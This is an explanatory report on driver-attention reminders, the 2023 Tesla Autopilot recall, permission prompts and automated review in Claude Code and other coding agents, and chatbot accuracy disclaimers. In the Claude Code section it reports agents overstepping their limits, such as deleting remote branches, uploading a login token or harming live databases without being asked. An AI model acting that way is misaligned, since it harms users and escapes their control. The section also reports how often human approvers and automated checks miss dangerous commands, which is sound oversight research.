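But a good sensor isn't enough, because the weak Chevrolet chime also depended on whether the belt was fastened. The Subaru and BMW chimes added persistence. A driver can wait out a seven-second chime, but ignoring one that never stops means hearing it for the whole trip. The gear-shift interlock also responded to the belt and had a stronger consequence than any chime, yet it was only about half as effective as the persistent chimes.

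The tasks also differ. Fastening a seat belt takes a couple of seconds and protects the driver for the rest of the trip, whereas supervising a car takes continuous effort, which the driver has to resume after every lapse. Many people who aren't wearing a belt have forgotten it and don't mind the reminder. A driver who is reading a message with Autopilot on has usually chosen to, and may have turned Autopilot on to do so. Drivers would therefore resist attention reminders more than seat belt reminders, even if the car could measure attention perfectly.

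None of these studies separates the effect of the sensor from the effect of the task. A direct test would give drivers in otherwise identical cars the same reminders, in the same order and with the same timing, but monitor some by steering torque and others with a camera that counts short glances. The researchers would need separate equipment to measure attention over whole trips, because a car's own log records only whether the driver passed its sensor's check.

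## The 2023 Tesla Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had on US roads, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The fix was an over-the-air software update, mainly stricter and more visible attention reminders. NHTSA, the safety regulator, closed its investigation in April 2024 because of the recall, and on the same day opened another to find out whether the update worked.

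### What the investigators found

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes reported through August 2023. It excluded 489 because there was too little data, Autopilot was off, another vehicle was at fault or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups.

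| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---:|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver would have had to react in the 109 frontal crashes with enough data. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those it was visible for at least ten. A car at 70 miles per hour covers more than 150 metres in five seconds. Yet in 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

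Ignoring reminders was not the whole problem, because these drivers had met Tesla's requirements for attention and still failed to see a truck. This is consistent with what the IIHS volunteers did when they learned to clear a reminder by nudging the wheel.

The crash files can't show how common such inattention was, because they leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. Inattentive drivers would therefore dominate any collection of avoidable crashes, with or without automation. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and found Tesla an outlier, with weak checks on the driver and unusually loose limits on what the system would do. Other cars let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed lane centring, but Autopilot resisted the adjustment and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted, which can discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also objected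 to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers with a permissive system. Tesla could reduce this mismatch by supervising drivers more strictly or by limiting what Autopilot would do and where. The recall mostly relied on stricter supervision.

### How the reminders became the remedy

NHTSA and Tesla met several times between 16 October and 4 December 2023. The agency presented its tentative conclusions and said it expected a voluntary recall, and Tesla proposed software changes in response. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) records that the company agreed to the recall on 5 December "in the interest of resolving" the case, although it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis.

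In its closing summary, NHTSA cited the recall as its reason for ending the investigation but did not explain why it accepted reminders rather than limits on use. Speed may have been a factor, since Tesla began releasing the update within days of deciding on the recall, and the update had reached about 90% of the cars by the first quarterly report.

The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes.

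| Part | Change | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An option to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two, which also changes how it turns off | Change to the controls |
| 2 | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls, such as stop signs, off the highway | Reminder |
| 3 | Closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on | Reminder |
| 4 | A one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail the attention checks | Penalty (lockout) |
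| 5 | Larger text, placed higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) | Message |

**Part 1** addresses the accidental cancellations, and is the only part of the remedy that changes how Autopilot works and not just what the driver has to do. Under the two-pull setting, a driver who turned the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but not the cruise control. The car kept its speed and began to drift, and the driver might not realise that nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. The reminders may have contributed, because drivers respond to them by turning the wheel slightly, and a somewhat harder turn cancels the steering. With the one-pull setting, the same movement switches off both features, and the car slows down enough for the driver to notice.

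**Part 2** applies on roads that Tesla did not design Autosteer for. The basic version is meant for controlled-access highways, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere both before and after the update. The update only made the car's checks on driver attention stricter as it approached an intersection or another traffic control.

**Part 3** covers drivers who stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot takes over. Tesla's filing gives no figures for how much stricter the monitoring became under Part 2 or Part 3.

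**Part 4**, a one-week suspension of Autopilot, is stronger but takes several steps to trigger. A driver gets a strike after a reminder escalates or after frequent warnings for inattention. Three strikes lead to a forced disengagement, and three or five disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera, lead to the suspension. By that description, a driver could collect nine or fifteen strikes before being suspended. The IIHS volunteer with 12 lockouts would probably have been suspended. The other volunteers would have kept Autopilot unless Tesla counted their silent reminders as "frequent warnings".

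**Part 5** makes the message easier to notice. The IIHS volunteers rarely had trouble noticing it, but they had to look away from the road to read the screen, so moving the text closer to the driver's line of sight could still help.

None of the five parts restricts where or when an attentive driver can use Autopilot.

### Doubts about the update

NHTSA opened its second investigation, recall query RQ24009, on 25 April 2024. By then it had found 20 crashes in cars with the update installed: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental cancellations. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries or deaths among them.

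The agency had also tested the update at its own research centre. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers could not identify any difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. The tests were preliminary, and they did not show whether warnings started sooner with the camera uncovered. But a driver can cover the camera, and some of the recalled cars may never have had one.

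The first part of the remedy, the one-pull option, was turned off by default in cars that received the update in the field. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and could turn it off again just as easily, even while driving. The people most at risk from an accidental cancellation are those who don't know it can happen, so they have little reason to look for the setting.

Tesla had also altered the third part after releasing it, changing the sensitivity of the extra monitoring and the period over which the car sampled the driver's behaviour. NHTSA did not say whether these changes made the monitoring stricter or looser. Tesla had released two other updates outside the recall, one to reduce hydroplaning crashes and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised the underlying problems with Tesla before the recall and wanted to know why the company had left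 these fixes out of it. The two updates suggest that Tesla could do more through software than the five parts of the recall.

### Twenty crashes and an unknown number of miles

The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate any of the three types of crash, though a reminder was unlikely to do so. Determining whether the update made crashes less frequent would require knowing how many miles people drove with Autopilot on.

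Twenty crashes in updated cars could mean that the remedy backfired or that it worked very well, depending on how many miles those cars had driven on Autopilot. Suppose that before the update there was one such crash for every 10 million miles on Autopilot. If the updated cars had driven 100 million miles by late April, 20 crashes would be one every 5 million miles, twice the old rate. If they had driven a billion miles, 20 crashes would be one every 50 million, a fifth of the old rate.

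Reported crashes were less frequent after the update, but this comparison is no better than the first as evidence that the update worked. NHTSA's review of crashes between August 2022 and August 2023 put 216 in the three groups, or roughly 17 a month. There were 20 between mid-December and late April, or fewer than five a month. But the update reached cars gradually, the later count was preliminary, and people may have been using Autopilot more or less than before.

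The crash counts are unreliable too. For the most part, Tesla's cars automatically report a crash only if it sets off an airbag or similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags go off in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. A damaged antenna or poor mobile signal can also stop the report. Most other makers relied on customers to tell them about crashes, so comparing report counts between companies would have been misleading.

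In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data that could settle the matter:

- **Mileage.** The agency wanted weekly totals after the recall for driving with Autopilot and the update, with Autopilot but without the update, and without Autopilot. It also wanted monthly totals back to January 2021.
- **Warnings and penalties.** Tesla was to count reminders, strikes, forced disengagements and suspensions by week.
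- **Each later crash.** NHTSA asked how many reminders the driver had received on that trip, what kind the last one was and how long before the collision it came.
- **The one-pull option.** Tesla had to give the number of cars with it on and off.
- **Tesla's own evidence.** For each part of the remedy, the agency asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes it would prevent and whether the company had tested it on people.

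The weekly mileage is the most useful item because cars with and without the update drove in the same weeks. An investigator could therefore compare their crash rates without mistaking the effect of winter roads for that of the update. The comparison would still not be a randomised trial, and owners who install updates promptly may also drive differently.

Counts of warnings are much harder to interpret. Stricter monitoring produces more reminders even if drivers behave exactly as before, and drivers who have learned to satisfy the sensor trigger fewer escalations without paying more attention. Examining the period just before each crash could help. If many drivers had cleared a reminder only seconds before crashing, as the Ford driver in San Antonio had, that would point to a fault in the car's test for attention.

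The same obstacle applies to other carmakers. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require makers of partly automated cars to report crashes along with the miles driven on automation. In its April 2026 letters, the NTSB closed that recommendation and classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Under the NTSB's new recommendations, cars would automatically notify the maker of a crash and record driver alerts, but makers would not have to report mileage.

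### Why 99% completion is not effectiveness

Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* of 28 January 2026. The main advantage of a software remedy is that it reaches almost every owner.

The 98.8% completion rate counts installations, so it would be the same whether drivers became more attentive, less attentive or only quicker at nudging the wheel. It also does not distinguish owners who turned on the one-pull option from those who never did. Completion rate is a fair measure of success for a recall that replaces cracked fuel hoses, because a car with a sound hose no longer leaks, but an attention reminder improves safety only when the driver responds by watching the road.

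### Tesla's defence and the case for limits

Tesla argues that whenever Autosteer is on, the driver operates the car, with hands on the wheel and attention on the road, and is responsible for it. In its filing, Tesla described the defect as controls that may not be sufficient "to prevent driver misuse", and the remedy as further encouraging drivers to meet their responsibility. The company has long maintained that Autopilot is not self-driving (The Washington Times, 2024).

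NHTSA found that an attentive driver could have avoided many of the crashes or made them less severe. Some drivers also do things that no attention reminder would prevent. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that, in a crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home in Texas, the driver of a Model 3 overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

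But the driver's responsibility doesn't determine what the maker should do. NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable and attributed it to the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. If Tesla can predict that some drivers will stop watching the road, it can design for them.

Critics wanted NHTSA to require Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. TechYes reported that in April 2024, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey urged the agency to use its recall power to prohibit some driver-assistance features on certain roads, and said it had missed the chance to limit Autopilot in the recall. That October, a dozen House members from both parties asked for restrictions on where and when drivers could activate such systems, according to the Motorcycle Riders Foundation's *Congress To NHTSA* (2024). In December 2025, the two senators introduced the Stay in Your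 Lane Act. According to Markey's office, the bill would ban operating self-driving technology outside the conditions its makers designed it for.

This kind of limit is a guard, so it would not depend on the driver's response, and it matches what Tesla says Autosteer is for. In one fatal crash in NHTSA's file, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. In another crash in the file, in North Carolina that March, a Model Y travelling at highway speed seriously injured a pedestrian getting off a school bus. The first road had cross traffic, so it was not a controlled-access highway, and the second was probably not one either. If Autosteer had been unavailable on such roads, the drivers would have had to steer themselves, though they could still have been distracted.

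The number of crashes a limit would prevent is hard to estimate because NHTSA's published totals do not divide the 211 frontal crashes by type of road. A limit would also take the feature away from attentive drivers, and it would not prevent crashes on the highways where Autosteer is meant to be used. Ford already limited BlueCruise to approved highways when the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia happened. After those crashes, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that would set a maximum speed for each automated system based on its capabilities. A speed cap could help on highways too, because at lower speeds drivers have more time to react and crashes are less severe.

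### The query and the verdict

RQ24009 appears to still be open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. The recall-tracking site RecallCheck listed it as open in April 2026 in *NHTSA Investigations*, and there has been no sign of a decision since. NHTSA has therefore not decided whether the remedy is adequate, while nearly all the cars have been running it.

It is also unclear whether Tesla has loosened its attention warnings. The change to the third part of the remedy could have loosened or tightened them, and there is no firm evidence of a later change. Many drivers say they can keep their hands off the wheel for extended periods, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). This may be because the rules are looser, but it may also be because Tesla relies more on the camera or because drivers use tricks to defeat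 it.

In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that predated the recall. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

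Tesla blamed the driver's negligence, not the design. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in the Eleventh Circuit that summer. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposes a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry in its *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

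The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver plainly wasn't watching the road. It isn't evidence of whether the new reminders work, because the crash happened more than four years before the recall.

### Drivers asleep on camera

On 9 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about an NBC News investigation. NBC had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Some drivers said they had evaded the cabin camera by wearing sunglasses or blocking its view, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026).

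The videos cover both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but also requires a fully attentive driver. NHTSA excluded FSD from the recall query, so videos of drivers asleep with FSD on are not direct evidence about the 2023 remedy. The total number of drivers who fall asleep is also unknown, so the 43 videos could show a tiny fraction of them or most of them, and some may be staged. If the videos are genuine, though, Tesla's monitoring does not reliably stop even the most obvious form of inattention.

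Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that Tesla reportedly introduced with a 2025 software update: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." An attention reminder is supposed to bring the driver back to supervising the car, but this one encourages a driver whom the car has just judged drowsy to use a system that needs supervision. Crash rates for drowsy drivers would be needed to show that they are safer with FSD on than without it, as Tesla might argue, and even the general figures are in dispute. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's safety statistics for FSD were misleading and incomplete, and criticised gaps in the agency's own data.

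Crash counts are still published without the mileage needed to interpret them. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. The record could reflect more driving with the systems on, more complete reporting or more dangerous use.

NHTSA was already investigating a separate concern about FSD, whether it detects poor visibility and warns drivers in time. In March 2026 it upgraded that investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*, Tesla has conceded that its software fix would have prevented only three of the nine crashes in that case.

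Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the cabin camera against sunglasses, hats and obstructions, and what findings would lead it to treat the driver monitoring as a defect that requires a recall. He wanted an answer by 30 September. In late November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) still described dozens of such incidents in the United States and Canada.

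## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Tesla left most of Autopilot unchanged and tightened its reminders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead replaced most of the confirmations in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated check in August 2026. Claude Code had originally required confirmation before nearly every action.

### Why the agent asks

A developer gives a coding agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands to test the result and repeats these steps until the task seems finished. Commands it runs can also delete files, send data elsewhere or alter a live database.

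Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own log. An agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic said the model was overeager, trying to help but going further than the user intended.

Claude Code's original default was therefore to ask for approval before every file edit and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Such prompts add up quickly. When Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried an agent in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, the agent stopped for approval 9 times in one short test and 13 times in another.

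### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggests that many users were clicking through by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish that, because most commands are safe and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. As a rough benchmark, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer approved 713, or 99%, of 720 actions that OpenAI's Codex agent would otherwise have asked a user to approve. Claude Code's users refused a larger share than that reviewer did, although the two products require approval for different actions. The rise from 93% to 97% may mean that people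 became less careful, but the models may also have improved, or the more cautious users may have moved to other settings.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

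Switching prompts off can do more damage than misreading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command. Counts of reports don't measure how risky each habit is, but these show a harm from frequent prompts that isn't reflected in an approval rate.

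### Why users reject plans

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before changing any code. Users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests, so they had not stopped reading altogether.

A plan usually comes once, before the work starts, and describes the whole approach in ordinary language. Command prompts interrupt the work repeatedly and are much harder to read. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line. The contrast suggests that people give more thought to a rare question about something they care about than to frequent questions about details.

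The two rejection rates are hard to compare, though, because rejecting a plan is often just a way of revising it. The option in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell the agent what to change. If 40% of plans needed revision and 3% of commands deserved refusal, users who paid equal attention to both would produce roughly the gap that Anthropic observed.

Developers also seem to care more about the agent's direction than about individual commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Users responding well to plans is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous command. A plan also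 can't list every command the agent will later run.

### One dangerous command in each session

Measuring whether people notice danger requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

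| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the check alone.

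The overlap may depend on which commands the study used. Anthropic doesn't say how many different ones there were, and if there were only a few, the 116 misses could be repeats of the same few commands.

The experiment also can't show how often the check blocks safe commands, because every command it compared was dangerous, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's evaluation in March measured this for an earlier version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. That version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower.

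### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to make this change. It reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Anthropic's interest in the result doesn't make the experiment wrong, but an independent repetition would be more useful than any further analysis of it, and there doesn't appear to be one.

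The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have clicked through because they felt safe, like participants in the laboratory browser studies. Developers protecting their own projects would probably refuse more often. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was plainly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work can look routine. Both factors would tend to raise the testers' refusal rate.

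Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the fading response in the app-store experiment, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. They had also learned from at least 50 harmless prompts that the next one was likely to be harmless, and they may have been in a hurry to finish. A better test of fatigue would show the dangerous prompt at a random point in the session and give some testers a break before it.

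Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain little of the failure. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, before they had time to tire. Keeping everyone as alert as at the start would have raised refusals only from 13.6% to about 17%. Some testers may have already been used to such prompts from their ordinary work, and a fresh session would not restore their attention.

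### Experiments with more refusals

People refused far more often in two independent experiments, neither of which studied coding agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests in office tasks, with 20 people for each of four prompt designs.

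| Experiment | Requests that should have been refused | Share of those that people refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that states the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People evidently can refuse bad requests. One likely reason for the difference is that bad requests made up at least a third of the total in the two smaller experiments, which gave participants good reason to stay suspicious. Those participants also had little to do except judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done. Real use of a coding agent is more like Anthropic's set-up in both respects.

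Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would make people more careful. For one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and participants decided on the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task. They refused those 7 actions 53.9% of the time, no more often than people who were asked about every action. This suggests that cutting routine prompts is not enough to restore attention, though participants had little fatigue to relieve in a session of about 11 minutes. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. For example, 30 of the 34 people who were asked about every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers might welcome.

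Hossain and colleagues changed what the prompt contained. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and an ordinary prompt doesn't show that the file contains the detailed invoices. The new prompt showed the user's original restriction, the exact action and what would happen given the earlier steps.

Approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55% with the ordinary prompt to 24% with the new one. Most of the gain came from supplying the missing facts. With a plain chronological log of the same facts, approvals fell to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the new prompt could be due to chance. The new prompt also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and people turned down slightly more legitimate requests. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend nearly half an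 hour longer on them, so a fuller prompt is practical only if prompts are rare.

### What developers report

Developers' own accounts suggest that they pay more attention to riskier permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are, and their answers are hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 13.6% for plainly dangerous commands.

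In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. If an approved action deletes or leaks data, reading the code later can't undo it.

Telling developers about the risks may not help much either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

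### Replacing the prompt

Anthropic first released its automated check, called auto mode, as an optional research preview. Routine actions such as reading files and editing the project's own code go ahead without review. A second model judges most other actions before they run, using the user's messages and the agent's proposed action but not the agent's arguments for it. If the second model blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

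On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in VS Code. Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves.

A redesign had therefore been possible. Anthropic could not take away the agent's ability to run commands, but it could add a guard that works even when the user isn't paying attention. Running commands was useful enough to allow, but that never justified making the user's approval the main safeguard.

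Figures from real use point in the same direction as the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, auto mode's share would look lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if harm was just as common.

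*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test from April, found that the check missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and ordinary requests are usually clearer. Ambiguity was also a problem in Anthropic's own evaluation, where in most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Users know better than any software what they agreed to, so asking them makes most sense in these cases.

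Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its argument for the new default is based on how a typical user behaves, so a hospital or bank with trained reviewers might reasonably choose differently.

Reviewing the finished work can't reliably replace approving each step. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw work done by agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on tasks where they found them.

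### How other makers ask

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026, but made it optional. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can reach, and it needs approval only to go outside. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. With an automated reviewer, Codex stopped to ask the user only 3 times. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. The sandbox is a stronger protection than the reviewer because it restricts what a command can damage even if the reviewer approves it by mistake.

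Microsoft has kept manual approval as the default in VS Code, but common read-only commands run without a prompt, according to its *Manage approvals and permissions*. Users can also approve a particular command, website or folder, either for one session or permanently. If they want fewer interruptions, they can allow all actions or have an AI model assess each one, and VS Code shows a warning the first time they choose either option.

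The code editor Cursor also offers automated review, and its *Run Modes* recommends it for most people. In *Run mode not respected*, a user complained on the company's forum that an approval prompt included an already ticked box for enabling this review. Clicking "Run" to approve one command also changed the setting for later ones. A staff member agreed that the design was not clear enough about consent. Claude Code's prompts also offer a switch to auto mode, but as a separate answer the user must select. People who approve prompts by reflex would accept a ticked box without noticing it, so the number who switch that way is poor evidence that they prefer automated review.

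## Accuracy disclaimers in chatbots

Many chatbots display a permanent notice near the message box that the system can make mistakes. Unlike a permission prompt, it doesn't block any action, and it stays the same whatever the chatbot writes. Makers often put a longer version in their terms. *Natural language processing in the era of large language models* quotes OpenAI as telling users not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice.

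A disclaimer attached to every answer is a false alarm whenever the answer is right. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, four out of five disclaimers are false alarms, and that share grows as the chatbot improves. The disclaimer also doesn't indicate which answers to check.

### Two rates and a worked example

Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the rate at which users follow correct advice and the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A useful disclaimer lowers the second rate without changing the first much.

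Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions. The chatbot is right on 80 of them, and the user gets half right when answering alone.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No disclaimer | 90% | 90% | 77 |
| Disclaimer that makes the user warier of everything | 70% | 70% | 71 |
| Disclaimer that makes the user warier of wrong advice only | 90% | 50% | 81 |

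With no disclaimer, the user follows 72 of the chatbot's 80 right answers and gets half of the other 8 questions right, which makes 76 correct answers. The user also follows 18 of the chatbot's 20 wrong answers and gets one of the remaining two questions right, for a total of 77.

The disclaimer in the second row cuts the number of wrong answers the user accepts from 18 to 14. Its maker could truthfully claim to have reduced overreliance by more than a fifth, even though the user now gets six fewer questions right.

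In this example, each percentage point drop in how often people follow right advice loses 0.4 of a correct answer, while the same drop for wrong advice gains only 0.1. To break even, a disclaimer therefore has to reduce the following of wrong advice at least four times as much as the following of right advice. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, it would have to be 19 times as much. These ratios apply only if every mistake is equally serious. Where a wrong answer could poison somebody, preventing it may be worth losing quite a few right ones.

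### One disclaimer, two tasks

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both rates in an online experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice generated with GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made bad advice about as common as good advice.

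One group saw the plain advice. For a second group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know the user's full context. A third group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer.

When their first answer to an LSAT question differed from the advice, participants who saw the disclaimer followed right advice 71% of the time, compared with 66% for those who saw plain advice. They followed wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 56%. The disclaimer was the only one of the three interventions that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates.

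That result is fragile because it comes from two questions and barely reached significance (p = 0.04) in a study that made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number. Neither rate changed significantly by itself, and the disclaimer group's final scores were not significantly better than the plain-advice group's.

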